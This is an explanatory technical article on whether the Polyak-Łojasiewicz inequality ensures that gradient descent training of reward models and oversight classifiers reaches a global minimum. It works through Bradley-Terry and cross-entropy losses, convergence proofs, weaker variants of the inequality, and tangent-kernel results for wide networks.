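# Does the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality guarantee that training reward models and oversight classifiers reaches a global minimum?

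## What are reward models and oversight classifiers trained to minimise?

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to an AI system's responses, such as a chatbot's answers to prompts. Developers fit it to records of which responses people or other AI models preferred, then use its scores as the target when training a second model. An oversight classifier is a network that flags harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted material in what users type, what a model writes or the model's internal states. For both, developers choose a measure of error, and an algorithm adjusts the network step by step to reduce it. The algorithm alone does not ensure that the error gets as low as it could. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, a condition on the shape of the error function, would ensure this wherever it holds. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026)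 explains that, under this condition, every point where gradient descent can come to rest is a global minimum, and the error approaches its lowest value exponentially fast.

### Gradient descent and the places where it stops

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Write θ for the full list of them; in a large language model the list has billions of entries. The training loss L(θ) is the average error on the training examples when the parameters have the values θ. Its gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent starts somewhere and keeps stepping the opposite way:

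new θ = old θ − η ∇L(old θ)

The positive number η is the step size, or learning rate. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that a small η makes progress slow, while a large one can make training overshoot the minimum or even diverge. With large datasets, developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the path noisy.

Gradient descent stops changing the parameters where the gradient is zero. These points are called critical points, and they come in several kinds. For example, the function f(x) = x⁴/4 − x³/3 − x² has slope x(x + 1)(x − 2), which is zero at −1, 0 and 2. The point 0 is a local maximum. The point −1 is a local minimum, since no nearby point is lower, and f is about −0.42 there. The point 2 is the global minimiser, where f takes its lowest value, about −2.67. Gradient descent with small steps ends at 2 if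 it starts at 0.5, and at −1 if it starts at −0.5. The zero slope at −1 doesn't indicate whether a lower minimum exists elsewhere.

With two or more parameters, the loss can also have saddle points, where it falls in some directions and rises in others. One example is a two-layer network that multiplies its input by a, then by b. With squared error and a single training example with input 1 and target 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, but the loss is ½. Increasing a and b together from there lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it. Gradient descent with small steps converges to this saddle if it starts with b = −a. From almost any other start, it converges to the curve ab = 1, where every point is a global minimiser with zero loss.

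Real networks have dozens of layers, so they repeat this multiplication many times. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) states that training objectives often have many local minima, as well as many saddle points in nearly flat regions.

### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models are converted language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes the usual method, which replaces a pretrained language model's next-word prediction layer with a linear layer that turns the network's last internal vector into one number. If h(x, y) is that vector for prompt x and response y, the score is r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + c, where the weights w and the constant c are new parameters. Roitman gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

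NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The developers put a linear predictor on its last hidden layer and trained it on 82,000 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Some pairs came from human annotators. For others, the developers had a stronger model write a bad answer and a weaker model write a good one, so that the reward model could not judge responses simply by which model had written them.

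Such data contain no correct scores, only choices. To turn choices into a loss, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the preferred response wins at

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the preferred response, r₂ that of the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on the pair is −log P, with the natural logarithm.

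Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. Then exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so P ≈ 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

| Gap r₁ − r₂ | Probability P | Loss | Slope of the loss in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.27 | 1.31 | −0.73 |
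| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 |

The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − P), so pairs the network ranks wrongly contribute the most to the gradient, and pairs it already ranks confidently contribute almost nothing. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but doesn't reach zero at any finite gap.

In a simple example of gradient descent, the score is θ times a single feature of the text, which equals 2 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one. At θ = 1, the scores are 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31, and its slope is −0.27. With a step size of 1, one step moves θ to 1.27, which changes the scores to 2.54 and 1.27 and lowers the loss to 0.25.

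### The oversight classifier and cross-entropy

An oversight classifier scores one text at a time. The kind that needs the least compute is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest design, a linear probe, uses the activation vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It multiplies each vector by a weight vector, averages the results over the prompt, and adds a constant to give a score z. The estimated probability that the prompt is harmful is σ(z). If this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can step in.

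The training loss is binary cross-entropy: −log σ(z) for an example with the label "harmful", and −log(1 − σ(z)) for one with the label "harmless". A harmful prompt with a score of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a harmless prompt with the same score gives 1.31. Both numbers appear in the table for the reward model, and this is no coincidence. Write s = +1 for harmful and s = −1 for harmless. Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), cross-entropy becomes

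loss = log(1 + exp(−s z))

which is the logistic loss. Put z = r₁ − r₂ and s = +1, and it is the Bradley-Terry loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The main structural difference is that the reward model runs on two texts and subtracts, so the constant c in its score cancels out and the preference data cannot determine it.

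Deployed systems sometimes use a loss other than the plain logistic loss. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropies over the tokens of an exchange. The weights depend on the probe's own scores, so a theorem about the plain logistic loss would not automatically apply.

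### Spare parameters, and error on new data

A network is overparameterised when it has many more parameters than training targets to fit. The two-layer example with ab = 1 is a small case, with two parameters for one target and so a whole curve of perfect solutions. NVIDIA's reward model has roughly 880,000 parameters for every preference pair. Linear probes are much smaller. A probe that reads a single layer has one weight for each entry of the activation vector, typically a few thousand in a large language model, so whether it is overparameterised depends on how many labelled examples the developer has.

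Spare parameters make a perfect fit plausible, but they don't show that training finds one. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model with 435 million parameters. Its training data included 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic, so it had about 2,700 parameters for each of those pairs. After training, the model still scored the rejected response above the preferred one in 26% of them. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart. Ending training before the network had memorised the difficult cases would have the same effect, and the 26% figure alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

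Developers often stop training early because they want low error on examples the network did not see in training. A network that keeps lowering its training loss can overfit, meaning that it starts to fit accidents of the sample. NVIDIA's team made only one pass through its preference pairs, about 320 steps of 256 pairs each, and reported that longer schedules gave worse results.

Kramár and colleagues trained the Gemini probes on the same data for 1,000 passes and saw little or no overfitting on separate validation prompts. But probes they trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Doing well on new examples of a familiar kind is therefore weak evidence of doing well on a different kind of input. Performance on different kinds of input matters more for a monitor that has to catch people who are actively trying to get past it.

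### What a convergence guarantee has to specify

The phrase "global convergence" invites a misreading. In optimisation theory, as *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) explains, it concerns what a method does when it starts far from a minimiser, and the result may be only that the gradient tends to zero. On that usage, a run that ends in the shallow valley at x = −1 has converged globally. A guarantee of reaching the global minimum is stronger, and a typical one has this form: for every starting point in a set S, and every step size below some bound,

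L(θ after k steps) − L* ≤ (1 − q)ᵏ × (L(θ at the start) − L*)

Here L* is the lowest value the training loss can reach or approach, and q is a number between 0 and 1.

The set S might contain every possible parameter setting, or only a small region around certain random or pretrained starting values, and the theorem's practical value depends largely on which. Kramár and colleagues found that probes, especially non-linear ones, differed considerably from one random start to another, so they trained many and kept the best. They compared the probes on validation and test data, so the result doesn't prove that the training losses differed, but it is a reason to take the starting point seriously.

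L* is the lowest loss possible for this network on these examples, and it may be above zero. If the data contain the same pair of responses twice with opposite labels, no scores can bring the average loss on those two entries below 0.69, which is the loss when both responses get the same score. Such contradictions are likely in preference data because two reasonable annotators may disagree, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

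The speed depends on q. With q = 0.01, the distance to L* halves about every 69 steps. With q = 0.000001, halving takes about 690,000 steps, and a run of 320 steps would close about 0.03% of the distance. Both would count as exponential convergence. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind also both used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step separately for each parameter, so a result for plain gradient descent describes a simplified version of what they ran.

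Even a strong guarantee of this form covers only the training loss. It doesn't establish which of many global minimisers the network reaches, how that network behaves on new inputs, or whether the labels were right. If an annotator rewards confident wrong answers, a reward model that does the same will have a lower training loss.

The guarantee would supply a premise that other results have to assume. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) proved that a simple reward model, a small network on top of fixed text representations, predicts preference probabilities more and more accurately as the number of comparisons grows. They call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the global minimum, so they allow for a remaining gap in the training loss. But their theorem requires that gap to stay below a bound that shrinks as the data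 grow, and it does not give a training method that would achieve this.

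## What does the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality say, and why does gradient descent then converge?

The PL inequality relates the steepness of a loss to its height above the lowest value it can reach. Optimisation papers write x for the parameters, f(x) for the loss and f* for its lowest value, which leaves the letter L free for a different constant. In this notation, f satisfies the inequality if some positive number μ, the PL constant, makes

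½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ (f(x) − f*)

true for every x. The symbol ‖∇f(x)‖ stands for the length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. A loss that satisfies the inequality has to be steep wherever it is high, and can flatten out only as it approaches its minimum. For f(x) = x², the slope is 2x, so the left side is 2x² and the gap on the right is x². The inequality holds with μ = 2.

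Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published the condition separately in 1963. Polyak used it to prove that gradient descent converges exponentially fast. Łojasiewicz proved that every real-analytic function (one that equals a power series around each point) satisfies a similar inequality near each of its critical points. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) gives a general form in which the gap is raised to the power 2θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the PL inequality is the case θ = ½. Łojasiewicz measured the gap from the value at the nearby critical point, not from the lowest value overall. His theorem therefore also applies near a poor local minimum, so it doesn't show that training reaches the lowest loss.

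The condition got its name from Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. They showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives researchers had proposed over the previous 25 years, and that it gives a shorter proof of convergence. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, counted close to a thousand papers from 2025 that mention Polyak and Łojasiewicz together.

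### Why every critical point is a global minimiser

If x is a critical point, then ∇f(x) = 0 and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ μ (f(x) − f*). Since μ is positive and f(x) can't be lower than f*, f(x) must equal f*, so x is a global minimum.

By the same argument, one critical point anywhere in the parameter space that isn't a global minimum rules the inequality out. At the saddle of the two-layer network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient is zero and the gap is ½, so the inequality would require 0 ≥ μ/2, which no positive μ satisfies. Karimi and colleagues noted in 2016 that typical deep feed-forward networks have such critical points, so the inequality can't hold for them over the whole parameter space.

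Textbooks usually prove exponential convergence for a narrower class, the strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola in every direction:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y

*Lectures on optimization* (2026) derives the PL inequality from this by choosing y to be a minimiser, which makes the left side f*. The right side is a quadratic in y whose minimum value is f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ), so f* is at least that value. Rearranging gives the PL inequality with the same μ.

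A function can satisfy the PL inequality without being strongly convex, because it can have infinitely many minimisers, whereas a strongly convex function has exactly one. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out the extreme case of a constant function. A more useful example is linear regression with more features than data points, where whole lines or planes of parameter settings fit the data equally well. Its squared-error loss isn't strongly convex, but always satisfies the PL inequality.

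### From smoothness to a fixed factor per step

Because long steps can overshoot, the proof also needs a limit on how quickly the slope can change. A function is L-smooth if, for all x and y,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

For a function with second derivatives, this means that its curvature in any direction lies between −L and L. It follows that f can't rise above a parabola that touches it at x:

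f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Take one step of gradient descent with step size 1/L, so that y = x − ∇f(x)/L. The middle term equals −‖∇f(x)‖²/L, and the last term equals +‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L). Together they give

f(y) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L)

Each step therefore lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the squared gradient. By the PL inequality, ‖∇f(x)‖² is at least 2μ (f(x) − f*), so

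f(y) ≤ f(x) − (μ/L)(f(x) − f*)

Subtracting f* from both sides gives

f(y) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(x) − f*)

After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵏ times its initial size. This bound has the form described earlier, with q = μ/L. Optimisation papers call this linear convergence, although the gap decays exponentially. The proof doesn't use convexity.

Gradient descent also converges with other step sizes. For step size η, the same calculation gives the factor 1 − 2μη(1 − Lη/2), which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 2/L, and is smallest at η = 1/L. The upper limit cannot be raised, because on the parabola (L/2)x² a step size of exactly 2/L makes the iterates alternate between x and −x forever, and a larger one makes them diverge. Developers don't know L for a large network in advance, so they choose step sizes by other means.

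The inequality also limits how far the parameters travel. As the step size shrinks to zero, the path of gradient descent becomes a continuous curve called gradient flow. Starting from x, this curve has length at most √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ) and ends at a minimiser. It is therefore enough to prove the inequality inside a ball around x whose radius is larger than this bound, because the curve never leaves that ball.

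When each gradient comes from a random batch of examples, the guarantee changes. In their 2026 retrospective, Karimi and colleagues prove that, with a constant step size η of at most 1/L and gradient noise of variance at most σ², the expected gap after k steps is at most

(1 − μη)ᵏ × (initial gap) + ηLσ²/(2μ)

The first term decays exponentially, but the second is a floor that doesn't depend on k. A smaller step size lowers the floor and slows the decay. A step size that shrinks over time removes the floor, but then the bound on the gap falls only as 1/k. Their 2016 version assumed bounded gradients, which can't hold over the whole space because the PL inequality forces the gradient to grow without limit as the loss does. If the noise vanishes at the minimisers, as it does when a model fits every training example exactly, stochastic gradient descent can keep the exponential rate.

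### A non-convex example, and what the constant is worth

Karimi and colleagues illustrated the inequality with f(x) = x² + 3 sin²x, a parabola with ripples. Its slope is 2x + 3 sin 2x and its second derivative is 2 + 6 cos 2x, which ranges from −4 to 8. f isn't convex because the second derivative is negative in places, and the largest value gives L = 8. The only critical point is the minimum at x = 0, and the inequality holds with μ = 1/32.

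With step size 1/8, each step is guaranteed to multiply the gap by at most 1 − 1/256, or about 0.996. At that rate, shrinking the gap a millionfold takes ln(1,000,000)/−ln(1 − 1/256) steps, or about 3,500.

Gradient descent converges much faster here than the guarantee suggests. Starting at x = 3, where the loss is about 9.06, it reaches x ≈ 0.017 after eight steps and x ≈ 0.000002 after nine, by which time the gap has shrunk by a factor of several hundred billion. Part of the difference comes from the choice of μ, since the best possible value for this function, about 0.175, would reduce the guarantee to about 620 steps. The rest comes from applying the worst slope at every step, when the slope is relatively shallow only around x = 2.2. The curvature at the minimum is exactly 8, so 1/8 is an almost perfect step size there.

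The constant μ can also be far smaller. For the function ½(x² + 0.000001y²), μ is 0.000001 and L is 1, so the bound guarantees a millionfold reduction only after about 13.8 million steps. Least-squares problems also have a very small μ when two features are nearly identical. Karimi and colleagues recall a 2015 objection by the machine-learning researcher Francis Bach that, when μ is small enough, the exponential bound can be worse than the ordinary slower-than-exponential bound for convex functions for any realistic number of steps.

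They also concede that the inequality is hard to verify, partly because adding two functions that satisfy it can produce one that doesn't. For example, x² + 3 sin²x and its shifted copy (x − π)² + 3 sin²x both satisfy it. Their sum has a critical point at x = π/2, where its value is about 10.9, but its value at x = 0 is about 9.9. The critical point is therefore not a global minimum, which violates the inequality. So proving the inequality separately for each training example would not prove it for their total loss.

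### Why the converse fails

A differentiable function is invex if every critical point is a global minimiser. The PL inequality implies invexity, but an invex function can violate the inequality, either close to its minimum or far from it.

The function x⁴ has only one critical point, the global minimiser x = 0, but it is too flat near that point to satisfy the inequality. Half its squared slope is 8x⁶, so the inequality would require 8x² ≥ μ, which fails for x close enough to zero. Gradient flow still converges, but ever more slowly. Starting from x = 1, it reduces the loss a millionfold in about 125 units of time, and the next millionfold reduction takes about a thousand times as long.

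The function log(1 + x²) is too flat far from its minimum to satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality. It grows without limit as x grows, while its slope, 2x/(1 + x²), shrinks towards zero.

In two dimensions, an invex function can have two separate minima. Boumal and colleagues give the example (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)², which is zero at (−1, 0) and (1, 2) and has no other critical points, not even a saddle between the two minima. Along the curve y = (x + 1)/x², the function approaches 1 as x approaches zero and y goes to infinity. The gradient there tends to zero but the gap to the minimum value tends to 1, so no positive μ satisfies the inequality.

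Showing that a loss has no bad critical points therefore does not establish the inequality or the convergence rate it implies. Boumal and colleagues, citing earlier work, also describe the inequality as essentially necessary for gradient descent with a constant step size to converge exponentially on non-convex functions.

### Weaker versions, from global to local

Many losses satisfy only a weaker version of the inequality. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag organised these weaker versions into a hierarchy while studying problems in automatic control. In the simplest of these problems, the loss is (1 + k²)/(2k) for a positive control setting k. As k grows, the loss increases without limit but its slope never exceeds ½, so the global inequality fails. In *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025), Sontag says in passing that all strictly convex functions satisfy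 the global inequality. This control loss is a counterexample, since it is strictly convex. The claim is true of strongly convex functions.

Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, defines four versions of the inequality and gives example functions that separate them. In the table, h is the gap f − f*, and a, b and c are positive constants. Each function satisfies the version in its own row but not the one in the row above.

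| Version | Requirement | Example | Guarantee for gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | ‖∇f‖² ≥ c h everywhere | x² + 3 sin²x | Exponential convergence at one rate from every start |
| Saturated | ‖∇f‖² ≥ a h/(b + h) everywhere | √(1 + x²) − 1 | Steady decrease from far away, then exponential |
| Semiglobal | For every ceiling ρ, ‖∇f‖² ≥ c h wherever h ≤ ρ; c may depend on ρ | log(1 + x²) | Exponential from every start, at a rate that depends on the starting loss |
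| Local | The same, but for at least one ceiling ρ | tanh(x²) | Exponential from starts with h ≤ ρ |

In the saturated version, the lower bound on the gradient stops growing when the loss is high. The slope of √(1 + x²) − 1 is always below 1, so from a distant start the loss falls by roughly one unit per unit of time. Sontag calls this phase linear, meaning that the loss plotted against time is a straight line. This is slower than the "linear convergence" of optimisation papers, which is exponential. Here, exponential convergence begins only near the minimum.

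Under the semiglobal version of the inequality, convergence can be much slower from a distant start. For log(1 + x²), the loss at x = 100 is only twice the loss at x = 10 (about 9.2 against 4.6), but gradient flow takes nearly a hundred times as long to reach x = 1. All critical points are still global minimisers. Sontag shows that under versions weaker than the global one, the quadratic growth bound, f(x) − f* ≥ (μ/2) × (distance to the nearest minimiser)², holds only near the minimisers.

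When the inequality holds only locally, convergence depends on the starting point. The function tanh(x²) has its minimum at zero and flattens out towards 1 on both sides. At x = 3 its slope is about 0.0000004, so gradient descent with any step size below 1 barely moves. The local version also allows bad critical points at higher losses. For example, the network with loss ½(ab − 1)² satisfies it despite having a saddle at a = b = 0. Half its squared gradient equals (a² + b²) times the loss. Wherever the loss is at most 1/8, the product ab is at least ½, so a² + b² is at least 1 and the inequality holds with μ = 1. A run that starts in that region, with a step size small enough for the curvature along its path, converges exponentially to a perfect fit.

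The function e^(−x) fails even the local version, because its squared slope is h², which is smaller than c h when h < c. It has no minimiser, since it approaches zero but never reaches it. It also has no critical points, so it is invex only vacuously. Gradient flow from x = 0 pushes x towards infinity, and the loss at time t is 1/(1 + t). The logistic loss has the same kind of tail.

The condition is commonly stated as requiring the inequality on every bounded region of the parameter space, but this guarantees convergence to a minimum only with a proof that the parameters stay bounded. On any interval where x is at most R, e^(−x) satisfies the inequality with μ = ½e^(−R), yet it has no minimum, and the path leaves every bounded region. Sontag's levels avoid this problem by bounding the loss, which gradient flow never increases.

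### Nonlinear least squares in disguise

The global inequality is much more demanding than its one-line definition suggests. A squared-error loss f(x) = ½‖F(x) − b‖², where F(x) lists the model's outputs and b lists their targets, can satisfy it. The gradient of this loss is the transposed matrix of F's derivatives times the vector of fitting errors. Suppose the smallest singular value of that transposed matrix, counting one singular value per target, is at least σ > 0 everywhere. Then nonzero fitting errors cannot cancel out in the gradient, and the inequality holds with μ = σ². For ½(ab − 1)², the squared singular value is a² + b², which is the simplest case of what the theory of large networks calls the tangent kernel.

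Boumal and colleagues proved that, for smooth functions, this is essentially the only way. If f has derivatives of every order on ordinary Euclidean space and satisfies the global inequality, then

f(x) = f* + ‖φ(x)‖²

for some smooth map φ from the n parameters to k numbers, where k is n minus the dimension of the set of minimisers. The map φ is a submersion, which means that at every x, small changes to the parameters can move its k outputs in any direction. Minimising f is then the same as solving the k equations φ(x) = 0, and no parameter setting exists at which progress on one equation is locked to another. The authors expect a version of the theorem to hold for functions with sufficiently many derivatives, but one derivative is not enough. Networks whose activation functions have kinks fall outside it.

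Under the theorem, the set of minimisers must be a single connected piece that can shrink continuously to a point within itself, so it can't be a sphere or a cylinder. If it is bounded, it must be a single point. If it has the shape of a flat space such as a line or a plane, possibly bent, a smooth change of coordinates turns f into a sum of squares. A set of three or more dimensions can have other shapes, but f is still convex under a suitable new definition of distance. The two-layer network fails again because its curve of perfect solutions, ab = 1, has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. No smooth loss with exactly those minimisers can satisfy the global inequality.

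Sontag extended the theorem to the semiglobal version. A non-constant smooth function satisfies that version exactly when some smooth, increasing rescaling of its gap, mapping [0, ∞) onto itself, satisfies the global version. For example, the rescaling exp(h) − 1 turns h = log(1 + x²) into x². Both results describe the shape of the landscape but not the speed of training, because gradient descent takes its steps in the original coordinates. They also don't make the inequality easier to check, since finding φ for a real network could be as hard as understanding its loss.

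For networks with bad critical points, a guarantee has to rely on the local version of the inequality, and the proof has to show that training starts in or reaches the region where it holds.

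## When do large neural networks satisfy the inequality?

For squared error, the PL constant comes from the tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much adjusting the parameters to change one training output also changes the others. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant throughout training, gradient descent converges exponentially to zero error. Theorems about large networks differ mainly in how they prove this bound on the eigenvalue and in their assumptions about the network's width, initial parameters and training data.

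### From fitting errors to the PL constant

Suppose a network has p parameters and n targets to fit. As before, F(x) lists its outputs at the parameter setting x, b lists the targets, and the loss is f(x) = ½‖F(x) − b‖². Write e = F(x) − b for the fitting errors, and J for the matrix of slopes, with one row for each output and one column for each parameter. The gradient is Jᵀe, as noted earlier, so

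‖∇f(x)‖² = eᵀJJᵀe = eᵀKe, where K = JJᵀ

K is the tangent kernel. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the parameter gradients of outputs i and j. A matrix of this form has no negative eigenvalues, and eᵀKe is at least the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, times ‖e‖². Since ‖e‖² is twice the loss,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ λ_min(K) f(x)

*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2021) builds its theory on this link. In any region where λ_min is at least μ, the loss satisfies the PL inequality with constant μ and lowest value zero.

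For example, if the outputs on two training texts respond to the parameters in almost the same way, K could have 1 in both diagonal entries and 0.99 in the other two. Its eigenvalues would then be 1.99 and 0.01. If the model scores both texts too high by 1, the squared gradient is 3.98. If it scores one too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the loss is the same but the squared gradient is only 0.02. Gradient flow removes the first error about 200 times as fast as the second. The inequality must hold for every combination of errors, so the PL constant is the smaller eigenvalue, 0.01.

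The link also explains why the number of parameters matters. K has n rows, but its rank can't exceed p. So if a network has fewer parameters than targets, then at every point x, λ_min is zero and some nonzero list of errors e satisfies Ke = 0. Liu and colleagues point out that if the targets are F(x) − e, the gradient at x is zero while the loss is positive. Such a network therefore can't satisfy the inequality, with the lowest loss taken as zero, for every possible set of targets.

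A particular problem may still satisfy the ordinary inequality, which measures the gap from the lowest loss the model can reach. For example, a model that outputs its single parameter θ on two examples, with targets 0 and 1, has loss (θ − ½)² + ¼. The model can't fit both targets, and its tangent kernel has a zero eigenvalue, but the loss is a parabola and satisfies the inequality with μ = 2.

When a model has more parameters than its n targets, λ_min is typically zero only on a thin set of dimension n − 1. For the two-layer network with loss ½(ab − 1)², which has one target, this set is the single point a = b = 0. Liu and colleagues therefore expect the inequality to hold at most parameter settings of an overparameterised model, with a constant that shrinks near the exceptional set. This argument only counts parameters and targets, so it can fail for particular data. If the same text appears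 twice in the training set, J has two identical rows and λ_min is zero however many parameters the network has. NVIDIA's reward model has 880,000 parameters per preference pair, but near-duplicates among the pairs could still make its PL constant tiny.

### Wide networks near a random starting point

Nobody can compute λ_min at every parameter setting, so proofs usually bound it at the start of training and then limit how much K can change. Let λ₀ be the value of λ_min at the starting point x₀, and let C be the most that K can change per unit of distance in parameter space. Then λ_min is at least λ₀ − Cr at distance r from x₀. The proof succeeds if the inequality holds with constant μ in a ball of radius at least √(2f(x₀)/μ) around x₀, by the earlier bound on path length.

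Suppose λ₀ is 0.1, the initial loss is 1, and we want to guarantee μ = 0.05. The path is at most √(2/0.05) ≈ 6.3 long. λ_min must fall by no more than 0.05 over that distance, so C can be at most about 0.05/6.3 ≈ 0.008. A higher initial loss would lengthen the path, so the kernel would have to change even more slowly along it.

Liu and colleagues proved that width provides this steadiness. They studied feedforward networks with smooth activation functions, whose weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and in which each layer divides its sums by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. C depends on the second derivatives of the outputs. If the output layer is linear, these derivatives shrink roughly as 1/√m within a ball of fixed radius, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. This happens because each unit contributes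 only a small part of the output, so adjusting one has little effect on the slopes of the rest. If C is 0.07 in a given ball, it would be about 0.007 in a network a hundred times as wide, which is enough for the example above. The initial errors don't grow with width, and earlier theorems show that λ₀ stays positive if the training data are not degenerate. A wide enough network therefore converges exponentially to zero training loss, with high probability over the random start.

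The width that the proof requires is very large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

m ≥ n R^(6H+2) / (λ₀ − μ)²

where R is the radius of the ball and H is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the radius multiplies the required width by 2^(6H+2), which is about 16,000 for two hidden layers and about 2 × 10²² for twelve. The bound is sufficient rather than necessary, and narrower networks may well behave in the same way, but it can't certify a real network of any depth.

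In such a network, each parameter barely moves because a great many parameters share the movement. The total distance doesn't shrink to zero, since the initial errors have a fixed size and the outputs can change only at a limited rate as the parameters move. If a billion parameters share a total distance of 10 evenly, each moves by 10/√1,000,000,000, or about 0.0003, while a typical weight has a size of about 1. Throughout training, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point.

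This makes the mathematics tractable but describes a limited kind of learning. *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that networks in this regime learn few new features and do substantially worse on new data. A guarantee of low training loss that holds only in this regime may therefore cover networks that developers would not want to use.

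Reward models also start from pretrained weights rather than random ones. The bounds on the kernel and on the path length apply from any starting point, so in principle a developer could check them at the pretrained weights. For 82,000 preference pairs, K would have about 6.7 billion entries, each the inner product of two gradients with one component per model parameter. Estimating λ₀ would take a lot of computation, and bounding C across a ball would be even harder.

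Liu and colleagues extend their results to convolutional networks, to ResNets (whose layers add their output to their input) and to training on random batches. For random batches, the inequality must hold in a ball whose radius grows with the number of training examples and with the confidence required.

They also propose a weaker condition for models that can't quite fit their data, in which the inequality has to hold only where the loss is above some level ε. Gradient descent then brings the loss below ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). They conjecture, but have not proved, that many large models trained on large datasets stay where the inequality holds until developers stop training. The weaker condition would suit a reward model with contradictory labels better than the original, but ε has to be above the lowest loss the model can reach.

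### Critical points and minima where the inequality fails

None of these results makes the inequality hold over the whole parameter space. For example, suppose a standard deep network has no biases or skip connections, and its activation function is zero at zero, like ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) or tanh. If all its weights are zero, every hidden unit outputs zero, so a small change to the last layer doesn't affect the output. A small change to an earlier layer doesn't either, because the last layer multiplies the result by zero. The gradient is therefore zero, but the network outputs zero for every input, so the loss is positive unless every target is zero.

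Adding biases doesn't remove the problem. If all the weights are zero and the output bias equals the average target, the network gives the same output for every input, and its errors add up to zero. Each hidden unit has the same value on every example, so the errors cancel in the gradients for the last layer's weights and the output bias. The zero weights block the gradient to all earlier layers. This is again a critical point, and its loss is positive unless all the targets are equal. Skip connections carry the input past the zero weights, so residual networks need a separate analysis.

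Xu and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, no positive PL constant holds for all weights of a two-layer linear network either. Such a network multiplies two weight matrices with no activation function between them. The saddle at a = b = 0 is the simplest case.

The zero point doesn't contradict the theorem on wide networks, because it is far from a random starting point. A billion weights drawn from the standard normal distribution start about 31,600 units from zero, so a ball of radius 6 around the starting point doesn't come close to zero.

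A more surprising failure occurs right next to perfect solutions. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, whose output is the plain sum of the units:

output(z) = max(0, w₁·z) + max(0, w₂·z) + …

Training adjusts the weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on. The targets come from a "teacher" network of the same form, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The inputs z follow a standard normal distribution and have at least as many dimensions as the teacher has units. The loss is the expected squared error over this distribution, so there is no finite training set.

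If the trained network has exactly as many units as the teacher, the loss is strongly convex near every global minimiser, so the PL inequality holds there. Safran and colleagues proved that with even one extra unit, the inequality fails in every neighbourhood of every global minimiser where every unit has at least one nonzero weight.

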